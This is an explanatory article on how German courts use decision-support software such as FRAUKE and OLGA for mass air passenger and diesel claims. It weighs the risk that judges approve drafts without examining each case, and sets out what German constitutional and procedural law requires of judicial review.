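# Automated decision support and individual review in high-volume courts

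## Mass claims in German courts and the worry about automated rulings

Court decision-support software prepares or recommends part of a ruling, while a judge remains formally responsible for it. German civil courts are testing such software on mass proceedings, which are large numbers of separate lawsuits that raise nearly the same facts and legal questions. The usual example is air passengers' claims over late and cancelled flights. Local courts near Germany's larger airports received more than 121,000 of these claims in 2025, and some of those courts now use programs that extract facts from the file, sort the cases or assemble draft rulings. The best known is FRAUKE, a program for the local court in Frankfurt.

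Critics fear that judges will sign such drafts without examining each case. Supporters reply that the software handles routine work and leaves judges more time for the cases that need it. Both sides are responding to the large number of claims, which is due in large part to one European law.

### A fixed sum for a late flight

The claims rest on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004), which sets common rules on compensation for denied boarding, cancellation and long delay. A passenger can demand 250 euros for a journey of up to 1,500 kilometres, 400 euros in a middle band and 600 euros for the longest journeys. Each sum is fixed regardless of how much the disruption harmed the passenger, so nobody has to prove a loss.

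Many of the lawsuits rely on a rule that the Court of Justice of the European Union added in its *Sturgeon* judgment of 2009. According to the European Commission's (2013) summary, the Court held that passengers are entitled to compensation if they arrive at least three hours late. An airline also owes compensation if it cancels a flight less than 14 days before departure.

Airlines have one main defence, "extraordinary circumstances". An event counts only if it is not inherent in the normal business of an airline and is beyond that airline's actual control. The airline must also show that the event caused the particular disruption and that taking all reasonable measures would not have prevented it. A thunderstorm at six in the morning therefore does not by itself excuse a delay at six in the evening. Technical faults have also been disputed, and the Court dealt with them in another leading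 case, *Wallentin-Hermann*.

The EU has just revised these rules. According to the legal commentary in Mondaq's *Evolution Delivered* (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 2 October 2026 and enters into force on 22 October, but most of it will not apply until 23 October 2027. The compensation amounts of 250, 400 and 600 euros and the three-hour threshold stay the same. The member states had originally wanted a four-hour threshold and lower payments, according to taz's *Fluggastrechte in der EU*. The official summary in the European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026) confirms that the amounts and the threshold are unchanged. It also describes a new, non-exhaustive list of extraordinary circumstances that includes bad weather, unruly passengers and strikes by airport staff.

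Small differences in wording could still matter to a judge. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026) grants compensation for a delay "exceeding three hours", whereas the Commission's summary of *Sturgeon* uses "at least three hours". A passenger who arrives exactly three hours late may therefore face a new dispute over compensation. The regulation also lets airlines halve the 600 euros when the passenger arrives no more than four hours late.

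The revision could bring courts more suits or fewer. Airlines will have to tell passengers within 96 hours of the journey's end that they may have a claim and how to make it. According to taz, only a fraction of affected passengers claim at present, so this duty could lead many more to do so. But passengers will have to submit their request within nine months of departure, and airlines will have to pay or give reasons within 30 days. Quick payment would keep some disputes out of court.

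### Claim companies and the caseload

A lawsuit over 250 euros is hardly worth the trouble for one traveller, but claim companies collect many such claims through internet portals, pursue the airline and keep a share of the proceeds. Passengers on the same delayed flight have nearly the same case, so a company can reuse most of a statement of claim and file in bulk. MOPO's *Klagewelle in Hamburg gegen Fluglinien* (2026) reports that the Deutscher Richterbund, the German Association of Judges, regards the portals as a main reason for the growth in lawsuits. Claimants can also sue either at the airline's seat or at the place of departure, which concentrates the suits in a few places.

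The association surveyed the courts at 19 airport locations. The table combines its figures from the news agency report *Klagen von Fluggästen belasten Gerichte zunehmend* (2026) with those for Hamburg from MOPO.

| Local court | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne | just under 41,300 | 22,491 | down 46% |
| Frankfurt | about 16,000 | 19,374 | up 21% |
| Königs Wusterhausen (Berlin airport) | about 15,500 | 19,239 | up 24% |
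| Hamburg-Mitte | over 9,300 | 8,528 | down 8% |
| All 19 courts | about 131,000 | over 121,000 | down 8% |

The 2024 figure for Königs Wusterhausen is an uncertain estimate, calculated from the agency's growth rate. Berliner Abendblatt's *Erneut deutlich mehr Klagen von Fluggästen in Brandenburg* (2026) reports an increase of about 5,000 suits, which would put the 2024 figure nearer to 14,200. The totals also include some travel contract disputes, so they slightly overstate the number of pure compensation claims.

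The national fall was entirely due to Cologne; filings at the other 18 courts rose by roughly a tenth. The association attributes the drop in Cologne, where Lufthansa has its legal seat, to the airline's greater readiness to settle out of court. Lufthansa also reported a much more punctual year. Some claimants may have sued at the airports of departure instead of in Cologne, but the published totals do not show whether they did.

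The courts in Cologne, Frankfurt and Königs Wusterhausen together received half of all the suits. Frankfurt averaged about 77 new passenger claims per working day in 2025. These claims make up about 60 percent of all civil cases at many of the surveyed courts, and 93 percent at Königs Wusterhausen.

In the first half of 2026 the courts received 53,150 suits, 20 percent fewer than a year before, according to Deutschlandfunk's *53.000 Klagen von Passagieren gegen Fluglinien im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). This count covers 20 locations, so it is not directly comparable with the annual totals above. Suits fell at nearly every court, with Cologne this time the exception. The report *Weniger Fluggastklagen gegen Airlines* (2026) calls the overall drop the first marked fall since 2021. The association still expects more than 100,000 suits for the year and says the courts now receive twice as many as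 five years ago.

### How a local court decides a small claim

A passenger's suit goes to an *Amtsgericht*, the lowest German civil court, where a single professional judge decides. The case usually starts in writing, with the court sending the claim to the airline and setting a deadline for it to announce a defence. If the airline does not respond, the judge can issue a default judgment for the claimant after checking only whether the claimant's account, taken as true, supports the claim.

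If the airline responds, the two sides exchange written statements. Section 495a of the German Code of Civil Procedure lets the judge use fair discretion in setting the procedure for low-value claims, and the judge can decide without a hearing unless a party asks for one. So in many of these cases the judge decides from the file without ever seeing the passenger.

The judge has to determine whether the claimant held a booking on the flight, how late they reached their final destination, how far away it was, and whether the airline has already paid. If the airline invokes extraordinary circumstances, the judge must also decide whether it has proved the event, the causal link and the reasonable measures. The answers and the reasoning repeat from file to file, so text blocks are useful here. A text block is a pre-written passage of reasoning that a judge can insert into many rulings, for instance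 on why a certain kind of technical fault does not excuse the airline. Judges can keep such passages in an ordinary word-processing file. Decision support adds a program that proposes the passage or fills in the facts around it.

Critics call the danger rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposed ruling without individual review. Individual review means examining a case closely enough that a legally relevant difference in its file could change the ruling. By this definition, a judge may have reviewed a file in four minutes, or may have kept it open for an hour without reviewing it. Reusing a text block is not rubber-stamping as long as the judge would have noticed if the block did not fit the case.

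### The critics' argument

Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. The volume of claims leaves a judge little time for each case.
2. Decision support turns the judge from the author of a ruling into the checker of a draft.
3. Checkers in a hurry defer to the draft in front of them.
4. The judge therefore misses unusual cases, those in which a detail in the file ought to lead to a different result.
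5. Later correction is rare, so the mistakes stand.

The caseload figures give the first premise limited support. They count incoming suits but don't include how many judges share them, how many end in settlement or default judgment, or how long a contested case takes. Seventy-seven new claims a day would overwhelm three judges but might be manageable for thirty. The fall in early 2026 would also ease the pressure if it lasts and the courts keep their staff.

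The second premise describes a change in the order of work. A judge who writes a ruling has to look up the arrival time to include it. If a program has already entered the time, the judge can finish without opening the file. Careless rulings are still not inevitable, since many people check others' drafts for a living and do it well. The third premise is that hurried judges will skip the file. The argument depends mostly on this claim about behaviour, which cannot be established by counting lawsuits.

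An invented example illustrates the fourth premise. A plane from Frankfurt to Madrid lands four hours late because the airline had no crew, and forty passengers sue. Thirty-eight are owed 250 euros each. One had booked through to Málaga on the same ticket and arrived there four hours late. Her compensation depends on the distance to Málaga, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from Frankfurt, so she is owed 400 euros. Another switched flights and reached Madrid two hours and fifty minutes late, so he is owed nothing. Both details are in the booking records. The ruling goes wrong only if the program overlooks or misreads the detail and the judge then overlooks it too. With a program that reliably flagged onward bookings, the judge would be more likely to catch the first case than an unaided colleague on the thirty-ninth file of the week. How often the fourth premise holds therefore depends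 on the quality of the software as well as the judge's diligence.

The fifth is a problem because the sums are small. German procedure gives an appeal as of right only above a certain value, and a single passenger's claim of at most 600 euros does not exceed it. Otherwise the losing side needs the local court's leave, and few people would appeal over 250 euros anyway. Airlines and claim companies partly remedy this because they litigate thousands of these cases, which gives them the data and the motive to spot a recurring error, such as a program that always measures the distance to the wrong airport. They have much less reason to pursue a single unusual case, which is the kind that worries the critics.

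Supporters of this argument ought to concede that a mistake in one of these files usually costs somebody only a few hundred euros. That is a real injustice to the person, but it is much less serious than a wrongful eviction or prison sentence. The case for caution would be much stronger if courts used the same software in those cases.

### The rival argument

Supporters of the software point out that most passenger claims are routine, in that the result follows once a handful of facts are known. Much of the work on them is clerical: finding the flight number, copying the arrival time, pasting in the paragraph on technical faults. If a program does this, judges can spend the time saved on difficult cases. Some of these are passenger claims, such as a dispute over a storm with conflicting weather records, and others have nothing to do with flights. At Königs Wusterhausen, the 19,239 passenger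 claims made up 93 percent of civil suits in 2025, which implies that only about 1,450 suits concerned anything else. The tenants, neighbours and buyers in those suits need time from the same judges.

On this view, the critics also overrate current practice. A judge who pastes the same paragraph for the fortieth time is hardly its author in any strict sense, and tired people make mistakes when copying numbers. A program's draft should therefore be compared with a ruling that a hurried person has assembled from old ones. The courts also do not describe the tools as substitutes for judging. The court in Königs Wusterhausen has used a program called Kai on passenger claims since February 2025. According to a report by the news agency dpa, carried in Berliner Abendblatt, the court's spokesman said the program provides information faster but does not replace the judges' duty to check.

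In *Klagen von Fluggästen belasten Gerichte zunehmend*, Sven Rebehn, the federal managing director of the judges' association, called for standard software that would take in a case within seconds, compare it with earlier judgments, filter out the claims and propose a decision. He said it would simplify proceedings and noticeably relieve the courts. Deutschlandfunk reported that in September 2026 he was still complaining that no mature application existed.

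Relief for the courts is not enough to support the rival argument, because saved hours go to difficult cases only if somebody assigns them there. A court with a backlog may use them to get through more routine files, and a ministry may take faster disposal as a reason to appoint fewer judges. Either way, the time per case would shrink again, and the critics' first premise would hold even with the software in place. The rival argument also depends on recognising difficult cases early. A dispute over a storm is clear from the airline's defence, but the case of the passenger with the ticket to Málaga looks like everyone else's on the plane until a person or a program reads her booking.

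## How FRAUKE, OLGA and similar systems prepare rulings

With FRAUKE, the judge first gives the result of a case, and the system then supplies the text. Critics assume the opposite order, in which a judge receives a finished draft and only has to approve it. OLGA, which is in regular use, unlike FRAUKE, assists with appeals over diesel cars in Stuttgart. It is closer to what the critics assume because it sorts each appeal into a group that already has a proposed decision attached.

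### FRAUKE step by step

The name is short for *Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator elektronisch*, roughly "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator". The main official description is Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe* (2023), a joint press release with the Hessian ministry. It sets out roughly this process:

1. The judge enters the file number and picks a case category, such as weather.
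2. The judge selects the operative part of the ruling, the few lines that order the airline to pay or dismiss the claim.
3. The program takes details such as the flight data from the statement of claim.
4. From the judge's choices and these details, it proposes text blocks for the rest of the judgment, which consists of the statement of facts and the reasons.
5. The judge can display further blocks, for instance on case law about the event in question, and insert them.
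6. The judge edits whatever needs changing and exports the judgment.

Metz (2024), in *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz*, describes the same sequence and adds that the judge can finish the document with few adjustments. This is a vendor's promise, since Metz is an engineer at IBM, which built the program with the Frankfurt court. It will hold for most passenger claims if most of them are routine, but it is little guide to the rest.

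Neither the ministry nor Metz explains how the program chooses between two blocks that both seem to fit. Neither mentions a step where the judge must confirm each extracted fact. As they describe it, the judge must supply a file number, a category and an outcome, and can leave the rest as the program wrote it.

Choosing the outcome first gives some protection, because the judge has to take a position before the draft's reasoning can persuade her. But she can still pick a category and an outcome without reading much, for example because she decided ten claims about the same flight last week. If she wrongly dismisses a claim, the program will still produce reasons for the dismissal.

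Using prewritten text blocks removes a check that comes with writing one's own reasons. A judge writing that an airline took all reasonable measures may notice that the airline never listed any. With a text block, the sentence is already written, so the judge may miss the omission. Judges who already paste from old rulings would lose little by switching to text blocks.

The ministry says the details in the draft come from the statement of claim, whereas Metz speaks of the pleadings in general. A claim usually gives the flight number and the delay correctly. The dispute tends to surface later, in the airline's defence and the passenger's reply, so a program that reads only the claim would miss it.

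### A finished prototype without regular users

FRAUKE is well known but little used. The Frankfurt court and IBM developed it in 2022 as a demonstrator, a working model that shows whether an idea is feasible. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts list it as a completed project in their April overview of court software (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026). In *KI in Hessen*, an answer to a parliamentary question from June 2025, the state government (Hessische Landesregierung) called FRAUKE a completed preliminary project and said that no AI application was yet in regular use in its courts.

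Under a 2023 plan, Brandenburg was also to benefit from FRAUKE, but the court in Königs Wusterhausen uses Kai, which the presidents of the higher regional courts describe as a database of earlier passenger rulings with a chatbot attached. Hesse was preparing to pilot a successor to FRAUKE on state-run computers. The government said this development could eventually lead to an "AI judicial assistant" that prepares and supports a judge's work.

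There are no everyday FRAUKE rulings to search for overlooked cases. The fear that judges will rubber-stamp drafts and the hope that the system will save them time are both predictions about a successor to FRAUKE.

The parliamentary question also asked how Hesse measures whether AI in its courts works. The Hessische Landesregierung replied that the justice system estimates each pilot's potential efficiency gains and savings, checks the estimate while the pilot runs and evaluates the pilot phase at the end. It did not mention measuring how often judges catch a wrong draft. This is a serious gap, because a program could show large savings because judges had stopped opening the files. The government reported no savings from AI in the courts so far, since no AI system was in regular use there.

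Some quality figures exist for a simpler task, removing names from judgments. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the federal government considers the experience with programs that do this positive because they achieved higher hit rates than manual processing. Those rates measure the software's accuracy, not whether a judge would notice an error in a draft ruling.

### How OLGA sorts diesel appeals

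OLGA stands for *Oberlandesgericht-Assistent*, or assistant to the higher regional court. It is used for appeals in lawsuits by car buyers who say that the manufacturer installed software that cut emissions during official tests but not on the road. Stuttgart is home to major carmakers, and in 2023 more than 13,000 of these appeals were pending there, with hundreds of new ones each month. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how four panels of specialised judges handled them. The appeal documents often ran to more than 180 pages, and the few facts that mattered were not always in the same place.

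The judges on these panels decide which facts, or parameters, the program looks for. Typical parameters are the vehicle type, engine, emissions standard and whether the manufacturer has recalled the car. OLGA searches the judgment under appeal, the grounds of appeal and the response. It also identifies the parts of each document, which helps because a fact in the undisputed part of a judgment is more reliable than the same fact in one side's argument.

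The program then assigns the appeal to a case group, using categories that the judges derived from their own case law. Oberlandesgericht Celle's *Stellungnahme 18/158*, a statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, points out that each case group comes with a proposed decision. This reverses FRAUKE's order, because the Stuttgart judge sees a suggested result before she has settled on one herself, although Metz notes that she can check and correct the assignment. The court in Celle warned that automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output too much weight, might lead judges to stop thinking such proposals through.

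OLGA lets a judge open each parameter and see the passage it came from, so a misread engine type takes seconds to find. When the program finds several or contradictory values, it leaves the classification to the judge. Spoenle writes that this happens in quite a few cases.

Both features depend on the list of parameters. Suppose a buyer had already accepted a payment from the manufacturer, but no judge had made earlier payments a parameter. The case would be in the wrong group, even though every link led to a correct passage and no values conflicted. A judge can use the links to check what the program found, but she has to read the file herself to find facts that the parameters don't cover.

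Grouping also helps with planning. A presiding judge can filter for appeals with the same engine, emissions standard and law firm, and hear them on one day. Metz lists "standardised case law" among the benefits of the system. Buyers with the same car and the same facts should get the same answer, but the critics worry about buyers whose facts differ slightly.

### Templates for appeals without a hearing

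Under section 522(2) of the Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal court can reject an appeal in writing, without a hearing, if the judges agree that it obviously has no prospect of success and the case raises no legal question of wider importance. The court must first tell the parties that it intends to reject the appeal and why, and give the appellant a chance to respond. For these cases, OLGA fills in decision templates that the panels have adopted. It inserts the purchase price, the date of purchase, and the mileage at purchase and at the last hearing.

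The advance notice gives someone outside the court a reason to read the draft. An appellant's lawyer who sees that the template omits an important fact can say so before the decision is final. FRAUKE's local court rulings have no equivalent step. But many of these law firms also work with standard documents, and a firm with hundreds of appeals may read each notice quickly.

The templates were based on a reading of the law under which many buyers had no claim. That reading soon came into question when a regional court in Ravensburg asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, in case C-100/21, whether EU emissions rules protect individual buyers. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, raised doubts about the German position. It is hard to call an appeal obviously hopeless when it depends on an open question of EU law. Spoenle therefore dates what he calls a partial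 setback for OLGA to the Advocate General's opinion, which came before the judgment. The scheduling functions continued as before.

The Court ruled on 21 March 2023 that the rules do protect individual buyers. Following that ruling, the German Federal Court of Justice held on 26 June 2023 that buyers could claim "differential damage" of between 5 and 15 percent of the purchase price, even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. A template that rejected an appeal because the buyer had failed to prove intent was no longer enough to decide the case, so the judges had to define new parameters and case groups.

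The software could not detect that its templates were out of date, but the judges knew because every lawyer in the field was following the case. The episode is only weak evidence that judges would spot an odd fact in a single file, since such a fact gets none of the publicity of a legal change that affects thousands of files at once.

### Calculating what a buyer is still owed

The new law turned many appeals into arithmetic. A buyer has to offset the benefit of having driven the car, and also what the car is still worth. Call the purchase price P, the benefit of use U, the remaining value R and the differential damage D. The buyer is owed

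P − U − R, but never more than D and never less than zero.

If the value of the buyer's use and the remaining value together reach the purchase price, the buyer gets nothing. The project group planned for OLGA to pick out these cases automatically. It would take the mileage and other details from the file, fetch the remaining value from a commercial database, apply the judges' formula and pass the case to the panel. The panel could then reject the appeal without a hearing.

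An invented example shows how much depends on one number. A buyer paid 30,000 euros for a new car, and the court sets the differential damage at 10 percent, or 3,000 euros. The program reads a mileage of 120,000 kilometres. If the court assumes that such a car lasts 250,000 kilometres, the benefit of use is 30,000 × 120,000 / 250,000, which is 14,400 euros. With a remaining value of 16,600 euros the total is 31,000 euros, and the buyer is owed nothing. But suppose the 120,000 was the manufacturer's estimate and the car has really done 100,000. The benefit of use falls to 12,000 euros, the total to 28,600, and the buyer is owed 1,400 euros. (A lower mileage would also raise the car's remaining value somewhat, which would shrink this sum.)

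A link to the source passage is very useful here because it would show the judge at once that the figure came from the manufacturer's brief. As a more basic precaution, the panels also asked the parties for the missing data. In a 2024 test, each panel sent a standard request in up to 100 of its oldest cases in which damages looked exhausted. The panels planned to set a hearing date promptly if a claim remained and to use the template otherwise. After the test succeeded, the court gradually extended the procedure to all pending appeals.

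### Why the falling backlog does not isolate OLGA's effect

By autumn 2025, fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 diesel appeals filed in Stuttgart were left. Spoenle credits the extended use of AI with helping the panels reduce the backlog quickly. The software very likely did help, but how much is unclear.

The 28,000 figure includes every appeal ever filed, even those the judges closed before OLGA existed, while the figure of under 5,000 includes only pending appeals. The Oberlandesgericht Celle reported that about 13,000 appeals were pending in Stuttgart in November 2022. The backlog therefore fell by more than half, while new appeals kept arriving for part of that time. This is a large drop, but much smaller than the comparison with 28,000 suggests.

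In the same years, the Federal Court of Justice settled the main legal question, so appeals that had been waiting for an answer could move forward. The panels could also send the parties an estimate of the damages and invite them to settle. Some claims probably shrank because the owners kept driving. Lawsuits declined so fast in 2025 that, according to Spoenle, the pressure to build a similar tool for the lower courts eased.

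A fair test would compare Stuttgart with an appeal court that had a similar diesel caseload but no such software, or at least compare the hours spent per appeal before and after the software was introduced. Someone would also need to read a sample of rejected appeals in full, because wrong rejections reduce a backlog as quickly as correct ones. Spoenle reports neither hours per appeal nor error rates.

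### Other designs, from fixed rules to generated text

Most of the other German projects prepare less of the ruling than FRAUKE or OLGA. The table lists each project's status as the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte reported it in April 2026, except for Kai, whose use the court itself has confirmed.

| System | Court and cases | Status | What the judge or clerk gets |
|---|---|---|---|
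| FRAUKE | Frankfurt local court, air passengers | completed demonstrator | text for an outcome the judge has chosen |
| OLGA | Stuttgart and Karlsruhe appeal courts, diesel cars | regular use | extracted facts, a case group, filled-in templates |
| MAKI | Hildesheim and Osnabrück regional courts, mass proceedings | testing and development | a structured, summarised and compared file |
| Fluggastrechteverfahren II | Erding local court, air passengers | pilot for selected types of case | a draft judgment |
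| Kai | Königs Wusterhausen local court, air passengers | in use | searchable earlier rulings |
| XJustiz-Generator | Cologne local court, air passengers | regular use | names and addresses copied into the court's system |
| FRIDA | Frankfurt local court, traffic offences | pilot | documents assembled by fixed rules |

The tools that courts already use for passenger claims copy data or find old rulings. Tools that draft rulings are still being piloted, and Erding, the local court near Munich airport, is furthest along.

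MAKI, a project led by Lower Saxony, aims to help judges work through a file by structuring and summarising it and setting its contents side by side. Hesse has joined and plans its own tests. Unlike a program that drafts rulings, MAKI leaves the writing to the judge, but it still has considerable influence because it shapes what she knows about the case before she thinks about the outcome. If a summary omits the onward ticket to Málaga, she will assess the wrong journey, however carefully she reasons.

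FRIDA works with rules that people wrote in advance. The presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte (higher regional courts) consider such systems fully traceable, at least in theory, because a person can follow the path from input to result as in a decision tree. Rule-based systems cannot deal with a circumstance for which nobody wrote a rule. The presidents also remark that rule-based solutions often suit the courts' needs better than machine learning.

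Generative tools, at the other end of the range, compose new sentences whose wording no judge has approved in advance. A court in Los Angeles is piloting one such program, Learned Hand, to draft texts for judges, and UK immigration tribunals use Microsoft's general-purpose assistant Copilot. Generated text can cite judgments that don't exist, whereas a text block cites real ones even if it is wrong for the case. heise online reports that lawyers' appeal briefs in Germany have contained invented case numbers and judgments, and that Berlin judges reprimanded the bar for it.

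The Los Angeles pilot requires judges to review the drafts. This makes clear who is responsible, but it does not show how thoroughly judges read the drafts. A 2026 survey of 112 US federal judges about AI has the same limit. Such a survey can show that judges use these tools, but not whether they check the results, because those who skip checks are unlikely to say so.

### One delay claim from intake to ruling

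In a hypothetical case, a flight from Frankfurt to Lisbon leaves at 14:00 instead of 9:00. The distance is more than 1,500 kilometres, so the airline would owe each passenger 400 euros, but it blames a thunderstorm between 6:00 and 7:30. The judge dismissed several earlier suits in which nobody contested this explanation.

One passenger does contest it. With her answer to the airline's defence, she sends a photograph of a text message that arrived at 9:40, in which the airline said that a crew member had fallen ill and the flight was waiting for a replacement. Staff illness is normally part of running an airline, so she wins if it caused the delay.

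| Point in the process | How the message gets lost | How somebody catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The system stores the photograph as an image without searchable text | A clerk gives the attachment a meaningful name |
| Category | The judge picks "weather" because the airline's defence is about weather | The judge reads the passenger's answer and sees that she disputes the cause |
| Outcome | The judge repeats the dismissal from the earlier suits | The judge asks whether the airline has proved that the storm caused this delay |
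| Extraction | The program correctly copies the flight number and times, and has no field for the cause | The program records the cause that each side gives and reports a conflict |
| Text blocks | The weather block states that the storm caused the delay | The judge compares each factual statement in the block with the file |
| Editing and export | The draft reads well and nothing looks out of place | The judge opens the latest submission once more before signing |

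The ruling in this case is wrong, even though every fact FRAUKE extracts is correct and a test of its extraction would show no errors.

The judge has her best chance to review the individual case early, when she picks the category and the outcome. She still has a question to answer then, and the passenger's letter is the obvious place to look. Once the text block about weather is on the screen, she would need to doubt a sentence she has used many times before.

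The Erding design would make it harder to catch the conflict early. According to the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, its draft follows from data in the statement of claim, and this passenger sent her photograph weeks after that. OLGA's method would help if a judge had made the cause of the delay a parameter, because the program would then find a storm in one document and an illness in another and leave the case to the judge. A tool like MAKI might do better still, because it could show the two explanations side by side before the judge had chosen anything, if it can read a photograph attached to a reply.

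## What it means to examine a case individually

Suppose the passenger in the Lisbon example complains that nobody looked at her photograph of the airline's text message. The judge could truthfully answer that she spent twenty minutes on the file, gave four pages of reasons and wrote the opening paragraph herself, but none of this would show that she had opened the photograph.

One can test whether a legally relevant difference in the file could have changed the ruling by imagining a second file, identical to the one the judge had except for one fact that legally calls for a different result. If her way of working would produce the same ruling on both files, she did not review the case individually. In the Lisbon example, one file mentions only the storm, and the other also contains the message about the sick crew member. A judge who dismisses every claim about that flight because she dismissed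 the earlier ones rules correctly on the storm-only file, but she has not reviewed it individually.

A correct ruling is poor evidence that the judge reviewed the case individually, especially in mass proceedings. Most of these files contain nothing unusual, so a judge who reads none of them will still rule correctly most of the time.

### Wording, length and time

A judge can write every sentence of a decision herself from her memory of last week's file, so original wording doesn't reliably show that she has thought about the case, though people often treat it as a sign that she has. A judge who reuses a text block may have checked each statement in it. Writing gives a judge a chance to notice a gap, but she may still miss it.

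Long reasons are weak evidence that a judge examined a case individually. Details that could only have come from the file are better evidence. In a flight compensation claim, two sentences noting that the airline blamed a storm but told its passengers at 9:40 that a crew member was ill show more attention to the case than four pages on the case law of extraordinary circumstances. Length is even weaker evidence when a program writes the text, since four pages then take the judge no more effort than one.

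If very little time was spent on a case, that can rule out individual review, because nobody can read a 180-page diesel appeal in half a minute. But a case was not necessarily examined individually even if someone spent a long time on it.

The time a judge needs also depends on what she has already read. Biallaß, a local court judge in Essen, discusses repeated pleadings in *Stellungnahme zum Einsatz von ChatGPT im Justizbereich* (2023), a statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. In her view, a judge need not reread a pleading if it is certain to be identical, apart from the parties' data, to one she has read in a parallel case and still remembers. This fits the definition, since an identical text contains no difference to miss. But if a court counted booking details as part of the parties' data, the judge would skip the part that contains the onward ticket to Málaga.

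### Where the test is hard to apply

The word "could" is open to interpretation, because almost any judge might notice almost any difference on a good day, though none notices them all. A sensible reading covers the differences that a competent judge would notice if she read the whole file. Even then, individual review is a matter of degree. For example, a judge who always checks arrival times but never opens booking records reviews her cases for delay but not for distance.

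Legal mistakes cause another difficulty for the test. Suppose the judge reads the message about the sick crew member but wrongly believes that staff illness excuses an airline. She would dismiss the claim with or without the message, so she seems to fail the test. Yet she considered the fact and got the law wrong, which is a different failing from rubber-stamping. The test should ask whether the ruling would have changed if the difference had mattered on the judge's own view of the law. Some cases remain awkward even then. A judge who has decided that photographs of text messages never prove anything may stop opening them and call this a legal view, but in practice she is not examining the evidence.

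Procedural rules also limit which differences between cases matter. In a default judgment, the judge does not have to test the claimant's account, so reading the statement of claim is enough for individual review, even if the claimant alleges a flight delay and the plane was in fact on time.

The largest problem is evidence, because the second file doesn't exist and nobody can make the judge decide the case again without remembering it. A court reviewing a single ruling has to infer from the reasons given and the course of the proceedings what the judge would have done with the second file. A pattern across many rulings can show more, for instance if a judge dismissed all forty suits over one flight in identical words, even though one included contrary evidence.

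Finally, the difference may change the ruling even though the judge doesn't notice it. If a program flags the ticket to Málaga and inserts 400 euros into the ruling, and the judge signs it without reading it, the passenger gets the right sum, which is a good result for her. Whether this also counts as judicial examination depends on who has to do the examining, and German law is fairly clear about that.

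### What German law requires of the judge

Article 92 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, entrusts judicial power to judges, and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. According to Biallaß, legal scholars almost unanimously conclude that software may not decide in a judge's place. Article 101 also gives parties the right to their lawful judge, the one general rules assign to the case in advance, and a program cannot be that judge.

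Nink (2023), a lawyer who wrote his doctoral thesis on algorithms in the courts, comes close to the definition used here. In *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung von Sachverständigen des Rechtsausschusses*, a statement for the same parliamentary hearing, he argues that a ruling must rest only on the circumstances of the individual case and the applicable law, and that similarity to a group is not enough. A strict reading of this would count against OLGA's case groups, but a judge who starts from a group and then checks whether the appeal belongs in it still bases her decision on the file.

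Neither of them reads the constitution as a ban on decision support, but they differ from some of their colleagues on how much the software may prepare. Biallaß points out that judicial independence protects the parties and is not a privilege of the judge, so a judge can violate it herself by adopting a proposal whose basis she cannot follow. Biallaß thinks that a complete draft decision is probably impermissible. She also cites the legal scholar Rollberg, who disagrees and expects judges to resist the temptation to work faster and to carry out their own final check. Much of this constitutional dispute depends on how judges actually behave when they have a finished draft in front of them.

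Biallaß sees less of a problem with preparatory work such as structuring a file or comparing texts, provided the judge independently checks the relevant factors before deciding, which includes studying the complete file. A court that met this condition would lose much of the time the software saves, though the exception for identical pleadings would recover some of it. She also believes the constitution would allow a language model to write out reasons that the judge has supplied in keywords. FRAUKE is closer to this use, because the judge chooses the outcome before the program proposes text, while Erding's draft judgments are closer to the proposals she doubts are lawful.

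Article 103 gives everyone the right to be heard in court. The judge must take note of what the parties submit and consider it, so merely accepting their submissions is not enough. Nink adds that a party may expect the person who hears her to be the person who decides her case.

Section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the judge to decide according to her free conviction whether a factual claim is true, taking into account everything the parties have put forward and any evidence the court has taken. Apart from a few statutory exceptions, no rule fixes in advance how much weight a piece of evidence carries. The judge may therefore disbelieve the passenger's photograph, but she may not ignore it. If a program enters "storm" as the cause of every delay on a certain day and nobody questions the entry, the entry has the effect of a rule of proof that is not in any statute.

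The same section requires the judge to state in the judgment the reasons that convinced her. In small claims, however, she often has to write very little. The reasons in any judgment need only be a short summary, and section 313a lets her omit the statement of facts when the parties clearly cannot appeal. She may then omit the reasons too if the parties waive them or if the court record already contains their essential content. Default judgments need neither a statement of facts nor reasons.

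In passenger claims where no appeal is open, FRAUKE would draft a statement of facts that the judge could lawfully omit. Omitting it saves time without any software, and the judge can still read the file carefully, but it gives outsiders less evidence of whether she did.

### When a court has ignored a party's submission

The Federal Constitutional Court presumes that courts have considered what the parties told them. A judge does not have to discuss every argument in her reasons, so silence on one point does not prove a violation of Article 103. The Court finds a violation only if special circumstances make it clear that the judge overlooked a submission or failed to consider it.

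In a 1992 decision, the Constitutional Court described one such circumstance, in which the judge's reasons fail to address the essential core of a party's factual submission on a question of central importance to the case, even though the submission was relevant on the judge's own view of the law and was not obviously unsubstantiated. The ruling must also rest on the violation, which it does if the Constitutional Court cannot rule out that the judge would have decided more favourably had she considered the point. This second requirement closely resembles the test for individual review, applied after the ruling.

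The Lisbon passenger would have a good case, because the cause of the delay was the central question, her message contradicted the airline's account, and the reasons mention only the storm. But if no appeal is open to her, she must first complain to the same local court under section 321a of the code, within two weeks of learning of the violation. She can turn to the Constitutional Court only if that complaint fails. Few people would do this over 400 euros. And if the judge has lawfully given no reasons, the passenger cannot point to reasons that leave out her message. The Constitutional Court has generally not required reasons for decisions that nobody can appeal.

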